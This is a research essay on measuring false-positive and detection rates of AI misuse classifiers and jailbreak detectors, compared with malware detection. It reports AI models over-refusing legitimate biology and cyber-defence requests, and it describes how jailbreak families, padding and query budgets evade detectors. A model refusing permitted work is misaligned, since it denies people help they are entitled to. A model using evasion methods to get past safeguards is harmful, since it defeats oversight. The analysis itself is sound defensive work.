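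A ratio of 100,000 is not absurd for biological weapons. Suppose a false alarm wastes a dollar's worth of a user's time, a pandemic costs ten trillion dollars, and one missed exchange raises the chance of a pandemic by one in a million. The expected cost of a miss is then ten million dollars, and the slope is 0.01. All three inputs are guesses, and the slope changes in proportion to each. The ratio would be far lower for a missed request for help with a phishing email.

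If a miss could be catastrophic and nobody can say how catastrophic, the developer has reason to fix the detection rate first. It can decide what share of harmful exchanges the classifier must catch, accept the resulting FPR, and then work on lowering the FPR. Malware developers usually work in the opposite order, capping the FPR and then looking for the highest TPR. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) show in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that the same statistical method can set a threshold to cap either false alarms or misses.

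The false-positive cap is the more trustworthy of the two. The method assumes that the labelled examples used to set the threshold resemble later traffic. That is reasonable for harmless conversations, which a developer has in abundance, but attackers change their methods in response to the classifier. A 95% detection rate is therefore measured only on attacks the developer has already collected. Some detection targets may also be unattainable. When Schirmer and colleagues used scores from Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, on conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, detection levelled off below 80%.

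Another objection to setting the detection rate first is that it only works if the company can act on every flag. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each one, 500 false alarms take about 83 hours and 10,000 take nearly 1,700, which is most of a working year for one person. If a company with time for only 500 reviews picked them at random from the 10,000, it would find on average fewer than one of the nine real cases. Reviewing the 500 with the highest scores instead amounts to raising the threshold.

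Blocking answers automatically avoids the queue, but it also blocks legitimate requests and may add little safety. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and agent software on biology tasks. They refused a significant share of routine research and still missed many hidden threats, partly because refusals depended more on a request's wording than on its biology. A task with alarming keywords might be refused while a hazard concealed in a protein file went unnoticed. Lowering the threshold of a detector like that would move it along a flat stretch of the ROC curve, adding many false alarms for few extra catches, which isn't justified even when a miss would be very harmful.

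### Which mistake developers limit first

*BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark for refusals in biology, describes some developers' safeguards as refusing broad areas of the subject and others as more permissive, at the risk of letting dangerous information through.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They scored each classifier by a weighted average of its error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They explain that real attacks are very rare and that they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts, but that flagging an occasional security question is acceptable.

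Google's weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for missed attacks apply to rates, not to individual mistakes, so they don't imply that one false alarm matters ten times as much as one miss. The weights correspond to a slope of 10. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, a miss at that slope counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. If one in 1,000 is an attack, it counts as much as 100. A developer can therefore limit false alarms first and still regard each miss as much worse.

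Anthropic has used both approaches. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. They compared how well the classifiers resisted attacks only after setting these thresholds. They say an earlier system's refusal rate of 0.38% on live traffic had limited its viability.

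Anthropic limited misses first with Fable 5, which blocked almost all biology queries at launch. In its launch post, the company wrote that it had "deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious" and that they were stricter than ideal. Silicon Canals reports that the model had to hand the question of what a prion is to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an August update relaxed the safeguards but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

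The change of approach makes sense if Fable 5 is more capable of helping with a weapon, because a missed attack could then do more harm. But the two policies may also be more similar than they appear, because the 0.38% is a share of all traffic. If biology made up 1% of traffic, blocking every biology question would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point, but it would make the model useless to biologists.

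Anthropic has made a similar tradeoff in cybersecurity. When it redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Programmers far outnumber biologists, so even a small increase in the FPR on their requests could produce many false alarms.

### What happens to a flagged exchange

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after the flag. The mildest response is to pass the exchange to a better classifier without telling the user, which uses some computing power and perhaps adds a short delay. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of one system to flag the vast majority of their collected attacks, and it escalated about 10% of traffic (about 5.5% in a later version). They set the second stage to limit false alarms instead, so that it flagged only 0.1% of WildChat when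 used alone.

In the example of a million exchanges, a first stage like the later version's would escalate 55,000. If the whole system refused 0.05% of traffic, as the later version did, only about 500 users would notice anything. Anthropic says a main advantage of the design is that the first stage can have more false positives, because a flag doesn't mean a refusal. But the first stage must miss few harmful exchanges, because any it lets through never reach the second.

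*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer security, calculates the effect of adding a second detection stage. Suppose the first stage has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the second has 85% and 10%, and 5% of items are real problems. If the two stages make independent mistakes, their rates multiply, so adding the second stage raises precision from 14% to 57% and lowers the FPR from 30% to 3%, but also lowers the TPR from 90% to 76.5%. If the second stage tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, much of the gain in precision disappears. The survey warns that using two prompts with the same model is effectively using one detector, with extra delay.

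Other systems divide the work differently. Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and consult a large language model only for scores in between, which made up about 8% of exchanges in one configuration. Because a very high score leads to a flag without further review, the upper threshold needs a low FPR of its own. OpenAI's first stage for biology, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, only determines whether the content is about biology. It flags legitimate biology by design, so its FPR would be very high, but that rate would not show how many biologists are refused an answer. Users need to know the FPR of the final decision that affects them.

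A visible switch to a weaker model is milder than a refusal. According to Anthropic's help pages, users of Fable 5 can see when an Opus model has answered instead. Hidden interventions are worse than visible ones for people wrongly caught, because they may trust a poorer answer and have no reason to rephrase the question or complain. Fable 5 at first had hidden safeguards against helping to develop frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised, made them visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Accepting a somewhat higher FPR in return for visibility seems right.

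Human review takes staff time and exposes a private conversation to a stranger. An account ban harms the user most. If a single flag were enough for a ban and errors were independent, an FPR of 0.05% per message would give a harmless user who sent 1,000 messages about a 39% chance of losing the account. A company therefore needs evidence from many exchanges before it bans a user, and a demand for high precision like Jebreel and colleagues' is reasonable for that decision.

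It is hard to calculate the precision of bans when even a careful investigation may not show which ones were justified. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) describes a report in which Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of possible concern over 30 days and said it had blocked multiple accounts. The people in its case studies were working scientists, and the company could not be certain whether they intended harm.

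### Who gets the false alarms

An average FPR can be low because most users never discuss anything that resembles misuse. Kramár and colleagues measured this for three language models used as classifiers and for their own probes. The table shows FPRs for two of the language models and the probe the researchers selected for further tests.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts | Harmless security prompts | Harmless security conversations |
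|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% |

If 1% of harmless traffic consisted of security prompts like those in the test and the rest were ordinary, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have an average FPR of about 0.44%, and nearly a third of its false alarms would come from that 1%. Again assuming independent errors, a user who sent 20 ordinary prompts would have about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm, while a security researcher who sent 20 such security prompts would have about a 95% chance. The test prompts were chosen to be difficult, so a real researcher would probably get fewer false alarms.

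Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for the probes using a set of ordinary prompts and a set of attacks. They used the harmless security questions only in training and in the final test. This avoids tuning the threshold to the test questions, but it also means that nobody set a limit on the FPR for security researchers.

Chemists and biologists can have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with separate classifiers, setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, so fixing the average FPR made the detectors equally strict for typical users but not for scientists.

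*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a legitimate request if it contained security-sensitive terms, and explaining that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. The most critical defensive tasks had the highest refusal rates. These were refusals by the models themselves, so a separate classifier might behave differently. But they show that a false alarm can harm security as well as frustrate the user, since a defender who can't get help may leave a system open to attack. The cost formula above misses this because it gives every false alarm the same weight.

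False alarms can also be concentrated in particular languages. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted a safety classifier to Taiwanese usage, including local slang and political terms. Its FPR was 3.7 percentage points lower than that of the strongest existing classifier they tested, a 94.9% reduction, which implies a fall from about 3.9% to 0.2%. This difference would hardly have changed an average over all languages.

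Raff, Filar and Holt (2020) point out in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* that a malware detector can be 99.9% effective across all customers while its false alarms are concentrated at one of them. They collected 58 harmless Office documents that a production detector had repeatedly flagged, mostly from two financial tools that many businesses relied on. The files' scores ranged from near 0% to near 100%, so no usable threshold would have cleared them all. They instead let each customer correct the detector locally, which reduced false alarms on such files by a factor of 23 on average.

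An AI developer might similarly give verified specialists a different classifier or threshold. *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues that an open consumer assistant and a platform for verified life scientists should meet different standards. It would make sense to set a separate FPR limit for each group and measure each group's FPR on its own work.

*BioFirewall* (2026) presents a screening system for AI agents that design genomes. The system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, but at 95% confidence its true refusal rate could still be as high as 1.03%, so the test narrowly fails to establish a limit of 1%. Establishing a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 plans with no refusals. The 288 plans also came from fixed templates that varied details such as the cell type, and outside the test set the developers found two ways that a change in phrasing caused false refusals.

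## Measuring the false-positive rate on real traffic

A developer who sets a false-positive limit of, say, 0.1% has to choose a threshold that will meet it on future conversations, but can only estimate that threshold from existing harmless data. The gap between the actual rate and the target depends partly on the amount of data, and often much more on whether the data resemble real use.

### Keeping the test set out of the choice

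The correct procedure needs two sets of harmless items besides the training data. The tester scores every item in the first set and sets the threshold so that the target share of them scores above it. With 100,000 items and a target of 0.1%, the 100 highest scores lie above the threshold. The tester then runs the detector on the second set at the same threshold, and the share of items flagged is the realised FPR. The share of harmful items flagged at that threshold is the TPR.

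Nguyen and colleagues found that every earlier malware paper they knew of had either set the threshold wrongly or not said how it was set. The usual mistake was to draw the ROC curve for the test files, find the point with the target FPR, and report the detection rate there. Using the same test set to choose the threshold and measure detection makes the realised FPR match the target automatically. No operator could choose a threshold this way, because it requires the correct labels of files that haven't arrived yet.

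Nguyen and colleagues compared this shortcut with the correct procedure and found that it gave a relative error of more than 30% in the detection rate at a given FPR in some cases. A 30% error is the difference between catching 80% of malware and catching 56%. The error generally grew as the FPR fell. It was smallest for the neural networks on the Sophos corpus, which had 2.5 million files for setting the threshold, and it grew when the researchers discarded most of those files.

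Milder versions of the shortcut appear in work on misuse classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the scores from pairs of classifiers, and chose the weight that let the fewest attacks through on the test set. This probably did little harm, since equal weights worked almost as well for their best pair. Kramár and colleagues drew some of their curves by varying a threshold on the test data, and argued that adjusting a single parameter was harmless. That is reasonable for a whole curve, but adjusting only the threshold was enough to mislead the malware researchers when they read a single operating point off their curve.

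To penalise detectors that overshoot the target, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a combined score:

score = TPR − max(realised FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR

In their example, a detector catches 90% of malware with a realised FPR of 0.11%. It scores 0.8 if the target FPR was 0.1%, but −9.1 if the target was 0.01%, because it then raised eleven times as many false alarms as the target allowed.

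The score can favour a detector that flags nothing, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. Such a detector scores 0, and in one experiment it beat three alternatives that detected a little malware but exceeded the target. The researchers note that the winner was equivalent to having no antivirus. The score is also very sensitive to chance when the target is low. On EMBER's 100,000 harmless test files, a target of 0.01% allows ten false alarms, and an eleventh lowers the score as much as losing ten percentage points of detection. It seems better to publish the target, the realised FPR and the TPR separately, and let readers decide how much an overshoot matters.

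### How many harmless items a test needs

If false alarms are rare and independent, the number of them in a test varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number, k. The 95% margin of error, as a share of the rate, is therefore about 1.96/√k. To know the rate within 20% either way, a tester needs:

k = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 false alarms

Dividing 96 by the FPR gives the number of harmless items.

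| FPR | Harmless items needed to know it within 20% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9,600 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 |
| 0.05% | 192,000 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 |
| 0.001% | 9,600,000 |

The figure of 96 is close to the 100 expected false alarms in Nguyen and colleagues' rule of thumb. Several prominent tests fall short of both numbers.

| Test | Harmless items | FPR | False alarms | 95% range for the FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
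| Android malware contest, at its limit | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 0.74% to 1.3% |
| First Constitutional Classifiers paper | 5,000 | rise of 0.38 points | about 19 | includes no rise |
| Nguyen and colleagues, strictest threshold | 2,834,441 | 0.00042% | about 12 | 0.0002% to 0.0007% |

The test in the last row is useful even though it breaks the rule. Twelve false alarms are too few to pin down the rate, but the entire range lies below the target of 0.001%, so the detector very probably met it. The detector may have been stricter than necessary. To leave a safety margin, the researchers had aimed for 90% of the target, or about 26 false alarms. A slightly lower threshold might have caught more malware.

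The middle row comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the design. They set their thresholds on two public datasets before measuring refusals on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, which is the right order. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic reported in its announcement of the paper that the rise was not statistically significant. The sample is large enough to show that the new system refused far less than an earlier prototype, which had refused about 44% of traffic, but too small to determine whether the new system refused an extra 0.2% or 0.5%.

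Cunningham and colleagues later cite this figure as a refusal rate of 0.38% and compare it with 0.05% for their newest system. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, for a classifier with a narrower policy and looser limits on false positives. They therefore don't show a more than sevenfold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic. The new system refuses about a third less than that.

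The sample sizes above assume that errors are independent, but errors on messages from the same person tend to be correlated. A chemist whose first question triggers the classifier will probably trigger it again. If each user contributes m messages and the errors on one user's messages have a correlation of r, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.1, measuring an FPR of 0.05% would take about 560,000 messages instead of 192,000. A tester can avoid much of this increase by sampling one message from each of many users.

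### When a threshold meets different traffic

Conformal calibration accounts for a small sample when setting the threshold. The tester ranks n harmless scores from lowest to highest and uses the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − target FPR), rounded up, as the threshold. A new harmless item is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most the target. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmless examples, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score. This guarantee holds on average over all the samples the tester might have drawn, so a particular sample of 999 still has a 5% chance of producing a realised FPR above 0.3%.

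*ConformalGuard* (2026) tested the method on language models used as classifiers, with a target of 1%. Conformal thresholds stayed within the target, while the alternatives missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average. But the test data came from the same source as the calibration data. If new users write different kinds of prompts, the guarantee no longer applies, and collecting more of the old prompts doesn't restore it.

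A threshold set on one dataset can produce a much higher false-positive rate (FPR) on another. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% FPR on one collection of harmless prompts and applied them to XSTest, whose safe prompts superficially resemble unsafe ones. The detectors flagged 27% to 31% of those safe prompts. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) moved thresholds between two sets of image-and-text prompts, also with a 5% target, and the worst FPR was 79%. Some transferred thresholds did meet the target, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones will.

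A classifier's false-positive rate can rise when only the legitimate task changes. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models during calibration. On new legitimate tasks with new kinds of source documents, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other at the same thresholds. For the first model, the stricter threshold had also reduced detection from 11 of 19 harmful replies to 1 of 19.

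Tests of Google's probes for cyberattack requests show that long prompts can cause many more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on non-coding prompts and deliberately tested on coding prompts. They also tested long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), made by attaching whole code repositories to ordinary coding questions. One probe's FPR rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82% on long ones, and another's from 1.9% to 44%. Both rely on the highest-scoring tokens in the text, so a longer text has more chances to trigger them. The FPR of the probe that the researchers selected for further tests rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%. A different probe had no false alarms on long prompts but missed 88% of the attacks hidden in them.

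The false-positive rate on live traffic can also be lower than the target. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on live traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Users get fewer refusals as a result, but a lower threshold might have stopped more attacks at the intended FPR.

Setting the threshold on harmless prompts similar to those the detector will face largely corrects the false-positive rate (FPR). *Train Once, Transfer Where?* recalibrated each detector on part of XSTest, and the FPR on the rest was close to 5% for all of them. The paper notes that this would happen with any scoring method, however poor. At that FPR, the worst detector caught 6% of unsafe prompts and the best caught 86%.

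### Twelve kinds of attack at a fixed false-positive rate

The most detailed study of this problem for AI is *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026). They tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals and, for comparison, a simple one based on perplexity, a measure of how unusual the text is. They tested each detector on four open models against twelve published families of jailbreaks.

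In one evaluation, detector thresholds were set for a 5% false-positive rate (FPR) on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied to 500 prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, which both contain messages from real users. A detector called MTK, which compares each prompt with 1,600 harmless and malicious examples, had an FPR of 11.6% to 27.2% on ToxicChat, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%.

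Bad luck in a sample of 200 prompts could raise the realised false-positive rate (FPR) to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than calibrating on Dolly, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of jailbreaking made little difference.

The researchers then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 prompts from real users, which brought MTK's FPR close to 5%. On Llama-2, one of the four models, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. It had reached 96.5% by flagging more than a fifth of harmless prompts.

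Some results for individual families were even worse than the averages. One family, which the paper calls SAA, adds a specially constructed suffix to a request. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for this family but detected only one prompt in 500. Most SAA prompts scored higher than most harmless ones, but almost all scored below the top 5% of harmless ones. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the family at a realised FPR of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. With 500 harmless prompts, those rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms, so allowing eleven more false alarms was enough to go from missing most of the family to catching all of it.

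At a target of 1%, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% detection on any model. The results for Llama-2, in percent except for the AUROC, were:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Detection at 5% target | Detection at 1% target | Realised FPR at 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5 | 36.3 | 1.2 |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 69.7 | 22.0 | 1.0 |
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 1.4 |
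| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 48.8 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 25.2 | 17.1 | 0.6 |

The perplexity detector's AUROC is barely better than guessing, while MTK's is excellent. But at the 1% false-positive target, the perplexity detector catches more attacks than MTK and raises fewer false alarms. It catches every SAA prompt because the suffixes look unusual, but it does poorly on attacks written in fluent language.

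Detection also depended on which examples MTK had in its bank. When the researchers replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling SAA, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA and reduced the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. MTK's published settings included a random seed for each model. Compared with about 50 alternatives, those seeds ranked first by mean AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but results from a single favourable seed are likely to overstate a detector's performance.

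The study is limited by its use of small models from 2023 and 2024 and of adapted versions of several detectors instead of the original software. The attackers don't know about the detector or respond to it, so real detection rates could be even lower. The 500 harmless prompts are far too few for a 1% FPR target, since they should produce only five false alarms. The best average, 41.6%, came at a realised FPR of 0.4%, or two prompts. The large gaps between families are hard to explain by such small counts, but small differences between detectors in the table mean little.

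### What counts as real traffic

Public chat logs are the easiest source of realistic data. WildChat has about a million conversations, enough to measure an FPR of 0.05% with some precision, although researchers often use only a small part of it. But people who agreed to share their chats with a free chatbot may differ from a company's paying customers, and chat logs contain little of the long, automated work that coding agents now do. Developers may also have used public logs in training, which would make a low FPR on those logs weaker evidence of a low FPR on new traffic.

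A shadow deployment, like the month-long one that Cunningham and colleagues ran on Claude, avoids these problems because it uses the traffic the classifier will face. It is probably the closest AI equivalent to testing a malware detector on millions of files. But only the company can run one, so outsiders have to trust its count or get access to check it.

A large sample can still contain too little data on the users most likely to trigger the classifier. For harmless security conversations, all the FPRs that Kramár and colleagues published are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had 61 conversations. The 11.5% FPR of the probe they selected would then represent seven false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 6% to 22%. The conversations were also synthetic. A developer with millions of real users could sample many more conversations from people who work in security,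 biology and chemistry.

### When the harmless data aren't harmless

The accuracy of a measured FPR depends on the labels on the harmless items. Malware researchers usually label files by antivirus votes, but their thresholds differ. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) requires at least four products to flag a file as malware, and *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends the same minimum. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset that labeled a file malware if at least 40 of 68 products flagged it and harmless if none did, and excluded the rest. A file that six independent products flag would count as malware under the rules of MH-1M or EMBER2024, but the Android contest and the dataset used in *RS-Del* would exclude it.

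*MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of malware for Apple computers, found files that no product had flagged but that researchers later linked to malicious behaviour. The study therefore looks for other signs that a program is trustworthy before marking it as probably harmless. Huang and colleagues took the harmless files for a second dataset from a Windows machine on which they had installed more than 300 software packages, and assumed that these were safe.

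Such errors can account for most of a measured FPR. In *Detecting and Classifying Android Malware using Static Analysis along with Creator Information* (2019), a detector flagged 423 supposedly harmless apps from Google's app store, or 0.83% of the total. The researchers looked these up on VirusTotal, which listed 329 of them as malware. Without those, the FPR would be just under 0.2%. This correction favours the detector, though, because the researchers did not check the unflagged apps, and any malware among them would count as a miss.

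Labels for AI conversations are less reliable. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing safety classifiers, and agreed with the original labels 72.5% of the time. In 15.2% of cases, they judged a prompt harmful that was labelled safe in the dataset. A classifier that agreed perfectly with these people would therefore appear to have an FPR of at least 15% when scored against the original labels. This kind of disagreement occurred for 18.7% of prompts written to disguise their purpose and 7.0% of straightforward ones.

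*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a classifier for AI responses, examined 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version. It judged that 66.6% were real mistakes by the model, 19.4% involved wrong labels, and 18.1% involved a difference between the benchmark's policy and the developers' policy, with some errors counted in two categories. *GLiGuard* (2026) also attributes a substantial share of its classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or doubtful labels. Developers have an interest in finding that their classifier was right and the benchmark wrong, so it would be better if outsiders did this checking without seeing the classifier's decisions.

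*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) uses a version of the antivirus vote. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each labelled the conversations, and the researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed. People decided the disputed cases, which is better than discarding them, as some malware datasets do. But the three models may make the same mistakes, much as antivirus products that license the same engine do, and a unanimous vote would not reveal them.

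Dual-use requests may have no correct label. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) groups its prompts into sets of three on the same topic, one benign, one malicious and one dual-use. Four computer science students checked whether the benign and malicious prompts were labeled correctly, and whether the dual-use prompts had plausible uses of both kinds. A tester can separately report the share of dual-use prompts that a classifier flags. Counting them all as harmless would inflate the FPR, and leaving them out would make it look better than what many scientists experience.

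Live traffic contains real misuse that nobody has noticed. If a share h of supposedly harmless traffic is in fact harmful, the measured rate is:

measured FPR = (1 − h) × true FPR + h × TPR

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is hidden misuse and the classifier catches 90% of it. A true FPR of 1% would appear as 1.01%, which hardly matters. A true FPR of 0.05% would appear as 0.059%, and one of 0.001% would appear as 0.01%, ten times too high. Hidden misuse also distorts the choice of threshold. If a developer sets the threshold so that 0.05% of traffic scores above it, and most of that traffic is real misuse, the threshold will be higher than it needs to be and some attacks will get through without benefiting harmless users.

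A company can estimate the FPR on real traffic by reviewing only the flagged exchanges, because nearly all the traffic is harmless. A sample of 192,000 exchanges with an FPR of 0.05% would contain about 96 false alarms. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each could check them all in two working days. Measuring the TPR on real traffic is much harder, because the missed attacks are among the exchanges the classifier didn't flag. If one in 10,000 of those were an attack, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 exchanges to find one.

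## Setting the attacker's budget

Because missed attacks are hard to find in live traffic, most detection rates come from attacks that testers carry out themselves. The testers have to decide how hard to try and how to measure their effort.

### What malware testers limit

Besides limiting changes to numbers, features or bytes, malware testers have to decide what the attacker knows about the detector and how often the attacker may query it. What the attacker knows can make a query limit pointless. For example, Doan and colleagues give the attacker a full copy of the detector, which the attacker can run any number of times.

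Malware researchers have already plotted detection against an attacker's budget at a fixed FPR. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) set Android malware detectors to an FPR of 0.5%, let an attacker change between 0 and 30 features in each of 1,000 malicious apps, and plotted the share that evaded detection. Testing at a single budget can mislead badly. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), a simple Android detector had an accuracy of 58% when the attack could add five objects to an app, and zero when it could add 25.

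The test must also require the attacker to keep the program harmful, because otherwise the attacker could evade the detector by deleting the malicious code. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, use four constraints, taken from earlier work, on edits to real programs. The attacker must be able to make the edit, the program must still do its harmful work, the result must look plausible, and the edit must survive any clean-up the defender does before scanning.

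### Altered numbers and altered files

Many tests skip these constraints and alter only the numbers that describe a file. This is much easier, but the altered numbers usually can't be turned back into a program. Edits to the program itself also have side effects. Code copied from a harmless app to disguise malware may add features the attacker didn't want.

Doan and colleagues give a reason to test on altered numbers anyway. Their lemma is that if a permitted edit to a real file gets past the detector, then some permitted change to the file's numbers does too. This is because the detector uses only the numbers, so changing the original file's numbers to match the edited file's has the same effect. So if no permitted change to the numbers gets past the detector, no permitted edit to the file does either. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) had already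 shown that a successful attack on the numbers is a necessary condition for a successful attack with a real file.

The lemma holds only if the real edit keeps every number within the bounds that the tester used. Doan and colleagues tried a padding attack on real malware that adds 100,000 copies of one byte to a file. If the file was originally 100,000 bytes long, that byte's share of it might rise from 1% to about 50%. If the detector records the share as a plain fraction, the number rises by nearly 0.5, which exceeds the largest budget in their feature tests, 0.3. Their detector caught nearly all the padded files, which is good evidence that it resists padding, but the lemma wouldn't guarantee that result for a file like this one.

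There is a second gap because the lemma requires that no successful change to the numbers exists, but a test shows only that one search failed to find any. For instance, Doan and colleagues' quick attack missed many changes that their slower one found.

The lemma doesn't work in reverse, because a list of numbers that fools the detector may not correspond to any working program. Herzog and colleagues therefore treat attacks on the numbers as a theoretical upper bound on what attackers can do. A detection rate measured with a strong attack of this kind probably understates how well the detector catches real edits within the bounds, and it doesn't measure how well the detector catches edits outside them.

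### Malware authors can make large changes

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, object to any limit on how much the attacker can change a program. Such limits come from image recognition, where they make sense. A spammer who alters a bank's logo to fool a filter has to keep the changes small, or the customer will notice that the logo looks wrong. The victim of malware doesn't look at its bytes, so its author can double its size without losing anything, as long as it still steals passwords or encrypts the disk.

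They propose limiting the kinds of change instead. Off-the-shelf tools can easily add material to a program, but removing some components may require the source code, which a criminal who rents malware often doesn't have. If the attacker can only add, the defender can build a detector whose score never falls when something is added. No amount of padding can then hide a program the detector would have caught, so the detection-versus-budget curve for additions is flat.

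This protection has tended to lower detection of ordinary malware, because harmless features can no longer count in a program's favour. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier detector of this type whose detection rate fell by about 13%. They report that their design avoids most of this loss and that none of five attack families evaded it. But they leave removal and obfuscation out of scope, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can do either.

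The objection is stronger for AI systems, because a user can rewrite a whole request in seconds. It still makes sense to limit the kind of access an attacker has. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares attacks in which the attacker controls only the user's message and gets a single turn. An attacker who can also write the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over the user's messages, has a different budget even with the same number of queries.

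### Queries, accounts, hours, money and expertise

Queries are the easiest part of the attacker's budget to count. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven jailbreak methods by how often they succeeded within a fixed number of responses from the target model. Every method needs queries, and outsiders can count them even on a closed commercial system. Queries are also limited in practice, because companies restrict how fast customers can send them and may suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious ones.

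Some researchers instead measure the attacker's budget as a single total of computation. He and colleagues object that outsiders can only guess how much computation a closed model uses, and that the total mixes resources with very different risks for the attacker. Calls to the target may alert the company, unlike calls to the attacker's own language model, which drafts and revises prompts. One of the eleven methods needed only 3.9 target calls on average because it first did a lot of rewriting on the attacker's side. He and colleagues therefore count the two kinds of call separately.

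Which attack succeeded more often depended on how many calls the attacker could make. Against a small open model, a method that plans its prompts with a second language model succeeded on 60.5% of harmful requests within five calls, while a method that submits random variations succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the random method succeeded on 96.0% and the planning method on 91.5%. A developer who tested only with the planning method would underestimate how often an attacker with 100 calls could succeed.

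Accounts are a more natural limit when a company bans users who trigger its classifier. Hours are the usual unit for human red-teamers, though an expert can do in one hour what takes a novice many. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, shows the size of that difference by comparing 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert's qualified. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations and 231 of the expert's did. The expert's success rate was therefore about 12 times as high against Grok and 26 times as high against Gemini.

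### How useful the answer still is

An attack on an AI model needs to get a useful answer, just as malware altered to evade a detector still needs to work. Getting past the classifier achieves little if the model can't interpret the request, and disguising a request can make it harder to interpret.

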